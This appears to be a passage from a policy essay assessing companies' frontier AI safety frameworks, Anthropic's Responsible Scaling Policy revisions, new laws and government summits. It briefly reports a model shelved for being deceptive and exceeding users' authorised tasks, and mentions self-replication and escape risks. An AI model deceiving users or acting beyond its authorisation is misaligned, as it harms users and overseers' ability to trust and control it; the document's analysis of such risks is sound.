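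Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes many of them. OpenAI has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI uses tests to determine a model's level, so the system depends on tests that bring out everything the model can do.

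The Seoul text gives companies a lot of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their governments "as appropriate", and can withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. The promises cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a signatory without such a model could argue that it doesn't need to write a framework. Companies can also change their approach if they publicly explain why. But they accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which ought to rule out very vague thresholds.

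### Who published

Four more companies signed after the summit, which brought the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what they published. By December 2025 the position was:

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
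| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, Minimax |

Twelve of the twenty had therefore published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The twelve included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which scored highest in the White House audit. Inflection, which scored lowest of the early White House signatories, had not published a framework.

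The timing suggests the pledge had some effect. METR's first review of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, and its March and December 2025 editions both covered the same twelve. Most of the new frameworks seem to have appeared in the seven months around the Paris deadline, and no other company published one in the next nine months. If companies had been responding only to growing danger, or to one another, we would expect the dates to be more spread out. The pledge cannot explain every framework, though, because Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Some of the other companies may have planned to publish later anyway, in which case the deadline only hurried them.

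Publishing a document was also only part of the promise. In February 2025 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original signatories had not fully kept it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). These included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published only a draft.

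The count does not seem to have changed in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in a version revised after February 2026, lists the same six companies as having published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, confirms this for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Twelve of twenty is therefore still the best available count for late 2026, though the evidence is most recent for those two companies.

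Publishing a framework is no longer voluntary for many companies. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed that code, so it may have written a framework that only regulators can read.

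A framework that appears or becomes more detailed in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the Seoul pledge is still working. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller recent versions with approaching legal deadlines. The pledge may still have made the laws easier to write by giving legislators documents to build on. That would fit Chayes and Chayes's account of soft law leading to hard law, although the same worries about AI could have produced both the pledge and the laws.

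### Chinese frameworks by other routes

The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, are among the six that published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable documents that other Chinese organisations have written.

The closest document to a Seoul framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names specific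 tests for this. The two organisations wrote the framework as an example for other developers, so it commits only the companies that adopt it.

Chinese companies have also made promises through their industry alliance. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess the safety of models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that added a promise to pay more attention to misuse in "frontier fields". The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and fixing problems but contain no threshold at which a company would stop.

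The Chinese state has issued its own guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the body that produced it as China's most influential on AI standards. Binding rules from 2023 require many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before release, but these assessments mainly concern content and ordinary security and do much less about catastrophic risks.

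A Chinese company without a published framework may therefore still test its models and worry about their risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Z.ai's chief executive signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, which no leader of the other eight companies in the AI Safety Index had done. But private tests and general statements do little to build trust between rivals. Z.ai has published no document from which an American official could learn what would make it stop developing a model.

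### What the published frameworks contain

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. These three elements make up the core of the Seoul promise, and only six frameworks have them all: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has none. So 60% of signatories published a framework, but by this measure only 30% published one with the main elements they had promised.

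Even 30% may be an overestimate, because METR records that a provision exists without scoring how firm it is. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, looked at this more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal to adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

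One criterion is whether a framework defines the most risk the company will accept in each area it covers, either by describing a scenario or by giving a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores run from 0% if the framework doesn't address this, through 10% for a bare mention, to 100% for an exemplary answer. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives figures for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and its framework refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

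Another criterion is whether a company states the probability of the harm as well as its size, and no company scored above 10% on it. A limit of one hundred deaths means little without a probability. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and another has a one-in-a-million chance. Both could exceed the limit, but the expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 0.001 for the second. If the company states no probability, outsiders cannot tell whether it would release both models, only the second, or neither.

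The overall scores were:

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Nvidia | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median is 18%. The six Forum members average 24% and the other six 14%, a smaller gap than in the White House audit.

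Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance, where the median company scores 20%. Most companies could therefore improve substantially without any scientific advance, for example by appointing a senior executive responsible for risk, a role that only Anthropic describes in detail. The combined score on risk analysis is only 39%, which may partly reflect how little anyone knows about measuring these risks.

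Small differences in rank depend on the weights. Without the governance group, G42 would fall from third place to fifth, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and Meta would tie with Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to be cautious about G42's rank.

### Promises with a way out

In their frameworks, companies commit least firmly to the steps that would hurt them most, such as pausing development. Many say that they "may consider" such steps or will take them "as appropriate", and do not make clear who would decide. No company scored above 50% on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI and xAI, which both scored 50%, had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development at its highest threshold, but does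 not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances.

Several companies also define acceptable risk by comparison with their rivals. Meta's highest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might not meet it if another company already had a similar one. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause.

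A company could adopt such a clause in good faith. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side shows it too, and a company that stops alone may lose its market without making anyone safer. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless enough to release it from its promise. If they all measure their risk against one another, they can also all lower their standards without breaking their frameworks.

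The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three core elements of the Seoul promise.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework, since nobody knew in 2024 exactly which safeguards would work. The Seoul text allows revisions but requires companies to explain them publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. An unexplained change breaks the Seoul promise even if the change was sensible.

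### Text, practice and an old yardstick

A score of 18% measures how a company did against SaferAI's 65 criteria, not what share of its promises it kept. The signatories never agreed to meet these criteria, and many, such as having a dedicated risk executive, go beyond the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Those industries also learned from accidents, while AI companies are trying to prepare for harms that have not yet happened. The criteria that require clear thresholds are closer to the Seoul text, so low scores on these are better evidence of a broken promise.

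The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company could score well for setting a precise threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. Reasonable reviewers could also disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers checked one another's scores and published their reasons, so readers can at least see where they disagree.

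More importantly, the study covers only what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. The company had said it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

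The Future of Life Institute also has some evidence of what companies do in practice, partly from a survey of them. OpenAI's outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A framework that requires testing before public release would allow this, even though a model could be stolen or escape control while only the company's staff are using it. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. But the institute cannot verify most of what companies report. For example, it lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented because the company said so in the survey.

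Scores can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored the last version published before 2026.

### Comparing the rankings

The AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. An overall score of 4.3 is an A+, and 2.0 is a C. The "current harms" column covers models' safety test results, privacy, reported incidents and military use.

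The last column of the table shows which companies reported under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report by answering a questionnaire about their safety practices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index: frameworks | Index: current harms | Index: overall | Hiroshima report |
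|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | B− | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D− | 1.32 | No |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | C− | 0.88 | No (outside G7) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | C− | 0.87 | No (outside G7) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D− | 0.47 | No (outside G7) |
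| Mistral | No framework | F | F | 0.33 | No |

The two rankings of frameworks have five companies in common and disagree on the order of only one pair, Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored those two one percentage point apart. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit descriptions of how a catastrophe could happen, and mark Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording. The rankings also cover different periods, since the index takes account of versions published in 2026 as well.

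This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence it supplied. They gave their own grades, so the match suggests that different reviewers read the same material similarly. The index also leaves out seven of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored, including Microsoft and Amazon.

The Hiroshima reports show only which companies answered and which didn't, so they can't confirm a detailed ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all submitted reports and have the three highest overall grades in the index. Part of this overlap is automatic, because submitting a Hiroshima report is one of the index's ten indicators of information sharing. Signing the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's own survey are two others. These results and the White House audit suggest that the three companies are more open about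 their safety work than most of their rivals, but all such reviews could overrate companies that write a lot.

The grades for current harms are a partial check on this, because they depend more on how models behave and less on what companies promise. The five companies with frameworks received grades from B− to F, and the four without received grades from C− to F. Alibaba and Z.ai, which have not published a framework, both did better than Meta and xAI, which have. A published framework is therefore a poor guide to a company's record on everyday harms. The frameworks could still achieve their main purpose of preventing rarer and much larger harms. A better test of that is what a company does when one of its models reaches a threshold and stopping would be expensive.

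## What companies did when a pledge became costly

Anthropic has left the fullest public record of such a decision. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to pause. It put expensive safeguards in place in 2025, then dropped the promise in February 2026, before its rules had required a pause.

### The promise to pause

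In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its own Claude 2 at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to have strong security in place before training such a model, and not to release it until experts had tried hard, and failed, to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

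To get enough warning of danger, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model crossing it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold just after one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, which would not be enough to make it dangerous.

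Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it now covered any less careful rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

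Anthropic had also missed some of its own requirements by then. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The second version of its policy then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Those changes may have been sensible, since rushing can make tests worse, but a company that relaxes a rule after missing it can keep a good compliance record without changing what it does.

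### What the promise produced

By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. Although it had no proof that the risk was high, it switched on the level 3 safeguards. These included tighter security and classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model.

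*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) offers unusually direct evidence that the pledge mattered here. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. The classifiers also needed help from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to run them cheaply on live traffic, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partner companies that offered the models had to run the same classifiers. This work was harder to neglect because the goal was public, the leadership supported it, and an officer was in charge of meeting it.

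This is testimony about what would have happened without the pledge, which audits of published documents can't provide. Karnofsky is hardly neutral, since he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. But he made the claim while arguing that other parts of the policy had failed, and he is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort. He is less positive about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal, but he worries that it also drew attention away from routine security work that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

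Anthropic relaxed two other requirements shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed its security standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text also excluded any employee who had access, or could request it, to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that criminals were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. That may be right, but when Anthropic switched on the new safeguards eight days later, it was meeting a standard it had just lowered.

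### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the level 3 safeguards had proved affordable but that one company might not be able to reach the next levels alone. According to a RAND study, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly, and ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

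Anthropic's main argument for giving up its promise to pause, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. A state in the two-state game faces the same problem when it holds back while its rival races. But by Anthropic's own account, this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected a pause to be costly and ineffective, so we don't know whether it would have kept the promise if the situation had arisen.

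Karnofsky adds a reason that has less to do with rivals. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to stop training, perhaps for years, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but a severe self-imposed penalty can weaken the test that triggers it, especially when the company also runs the test. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

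He also argues that a promise can be too ambitious to have any effect. The goal of blocking misuse was difficult but achievable, and people worked hard on it. The goals for the higher levels looked so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline stayed far away. If he is right, a more ambitious promise does not always change behaviour more than a modest one, even when the company means it.

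The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that are not hard commitments. Security against theft by states, which it had previously expected to need at higher levels, is now a recommendation.

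Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate most AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The second also becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic had five competitors and were independently 90% sure of each one's safeguards, it would be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

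| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; longer interval between tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more promise to define tests one level ahead |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard excludes more insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No promise to pause whatever rivals do; risk reports and roadmap added |
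| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies that the company may still choose to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | An internal oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside review of risk reports |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Company must disclose redactions; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance |

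Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic has met some of the roadmap's goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The system was meant to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Companies can evidently keep non-binding goals, but Anthropic chose goals it thought achievable and judged for itself whether it had met them.

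### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics say that Anthropic presented the pause as a firm commitment and abandoned it when it became inconvenient. The company's early statements give them good grounds. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In 2024, Anthropic said that the second version kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

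In its defence, Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, and it published the changes. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies. But he accepts that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about this is better than keeping a promise the company would not carry out. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. Yet they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far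 more criticism than disclosing the danger in a report. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

On the published evidence, Anthropic did not breach the text then in force by adopting version 3.0, because it changed the text through the procedure it had announced. But the change let down people who had relied on the original promise, and this matters for whether anyone should rely on the next one. If a company can rewrite its own pledge, the pledge gives a rival little assurance about what the company will do once keeping it is against its interests.

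### Google's late report and OpenAI's conditions

Google had made a promise that was much easier to keep. In 2023 it told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card until 22 days later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Google said the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), members of the British parliament accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them.

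The promises set no deadline for a report, so the two sides could disagree about whether Google had kept its word without disputing the dates. The late report does not show that Google skipped the tests, but outsiders could not examine the results while people were already using the model, which is when a report is most useful. Competition can delay companies in keeping even a promise that requires only some staff time and a little embarrassment.

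In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy by ten months, so Anthropic's change cannot have caused it.

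### Delays that no pledge clearly required

OpenAI nevertheless cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

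This decision was probably costly, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a fiercely competitive market. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it was not without a new product for long. The thresholds in its 2025 framework concern what a model can do, so the decision may have rested on an internal standard rather than a public pledge. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model than that a pledge caused it to do so.

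Anthropic announced its own delay two months later. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

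Accounts differ on whether Anthropic paused training or general release. The text of Nolan's article refers to training, as does *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. This matters because delaying only the release does not remove the risks of internal use.

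The delay came nine months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, so a company that drops a pledge may still do what it had pledged. The cost of the delay is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although other news may have moved the price. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut and could afford to wait. A company with less money and a rival close behind might have decided differently.

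Cases like these become public because they are dramatic or because a company chose to publicise them. A firm that quietly delays a model or skips a test may leave no public trace. Anthropic's lapses in 2024 are known because it listed them, and a company that published no policy would have had none to list. We therefore cannot use news reports to calculate how often companies keep their promises, or conclude that Anthropic is less reliable than a company whose policy has changed less. To measure reliability, researchers would need to follow every model that reached a threshold, including those that companies never announced.

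### From pledge to law

Some of what companies promised has since become compulsory. Anthropic and researchers at GovAI both say that Anthropic's framework and similar ones helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Karnofsky thinks this happened because legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, since existing practice shows that a rule will not slow the industry too much.

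This may also explain what legislators left out. Under SB 53, a developer still decides most of what its framework requires. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Karnofsky has seen no law come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. Legislators therefore enacted the promise most companies found easiest to keep, which was to write down their procedures.

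Making commitments legally enforceable can also change what companies write in them. Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for its own priorities. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the more ambitious promises, depending on how they interpret the law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing might suggest that it feared the promise would become legally binding, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the company gave other reasons.

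The EU's code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still meet those duties. The code resembles some of the more successful environmental programmes, which were backed by the threat of regulation, except that the regulation behind the code already exists.

There is little evidence yet that the new laws have improved compliance. The fuller frameworks of 2026 help outsiders check a company's conduct, but they do not show that the company follows its procedures more faithfully or that its models are safer.

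The US government has also used more direct pressure. In June 2026, an executive order proposed a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

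One order took two models off the market for 19 days, which Anthropic's own promise to pause had never done. This is strong evidence that a government can stop a release quickly when it has legal power over the company. It is weaker evidence that safety improved, because outsiders know little about the standards the government applies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not describe them. A company that cannot predict what will trigger an intervention may also struggle to prepare the right safeguards.

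In September the administration returned to voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

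### Companies that ask to be bound

A company that cannot stop unless its competitors do has a reason to want a law that stops everyone. Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic on this point in early 2026, arguing that, by its own reasoning, it should be advocating for regulation much more strongly.

Pressure also came from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

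*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access like that of employees. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. The government could also block a company from training or releasing a model that reached a capability threshold without better safeguards.

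That last proposal would hold every American developer to something close to the promise Anthropic had dropped. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument about competitors, and a company that only wanted to avoid restraint would have little reason to propose it. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and is trying out the waiting period, but for only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law.

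David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But several parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking a monopoly would probably ask for the opposite. Whether the plan is fair to smaller firms would depend on details Amodei has not settled, such as which models it covers and who pays for the tests.

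Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Mowshowitz supports much of it but considers the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry woefully inadequate. On the day of the company's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

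An American law could stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it could not bind China. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. China might not accept limits on those terms, because the chip restrictions are meant to keep it behind.

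## What governments did after signing AI declarations

Amodei's plan depends on the United States and China, which have agreed on very little about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and have since made each other a few promises, none of them binding. Other governments have promised more. Nobody has scored governments' promises item by item, as Wang and colleagues did for companies, so the best evidence is usually the order of events. If a government started doing something before it signed a declaration, the declaration probably did not cause it.

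### The summits

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, governments began to create AI safety institutes, public bodies whose researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. The Bletchley declaration deserves little credit for the first two. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million in April 2023, before it announced the summit. The American institute took on work that Biden had assigned to the national standards agency in an executive order two days before the declaration. The summits may have done more to bring about the later institutes. South Korea's president, for example, had an obvious reason to want something to announce when he hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and he announced plans for an institute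 there.

At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that government experts should help test new models before release. Six months later, Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the British AI safety institute access to their models before release. By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But the American institute had signed separate agreements with both companies that August, which may explain the change better than the Bletchley agreement does.

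In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to link their institutes, and that November nine countries and the EU launched an international network, which China has not joined. The launch came within six months of the promise, so the Seoul text may well have had some effect, though Britain and the United States had already agreed in April to work together on testing. In the network's modest first joint exercise, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one of Meta's models on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. This was useful practice in running tests together, but it did not cover the catastrophic risks that governments had warned about at Bletchley.

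The shared scientific report is the result most clearly attributable to the summits. Governments agreed at Bletchley to support it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then led an international team that published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated members of its advisory panel. Scientists were already writing reviews of AI risk, but they would have struggled to assemble such a panel without a mandate from governments. Still, no government promised to act on the report's findings.

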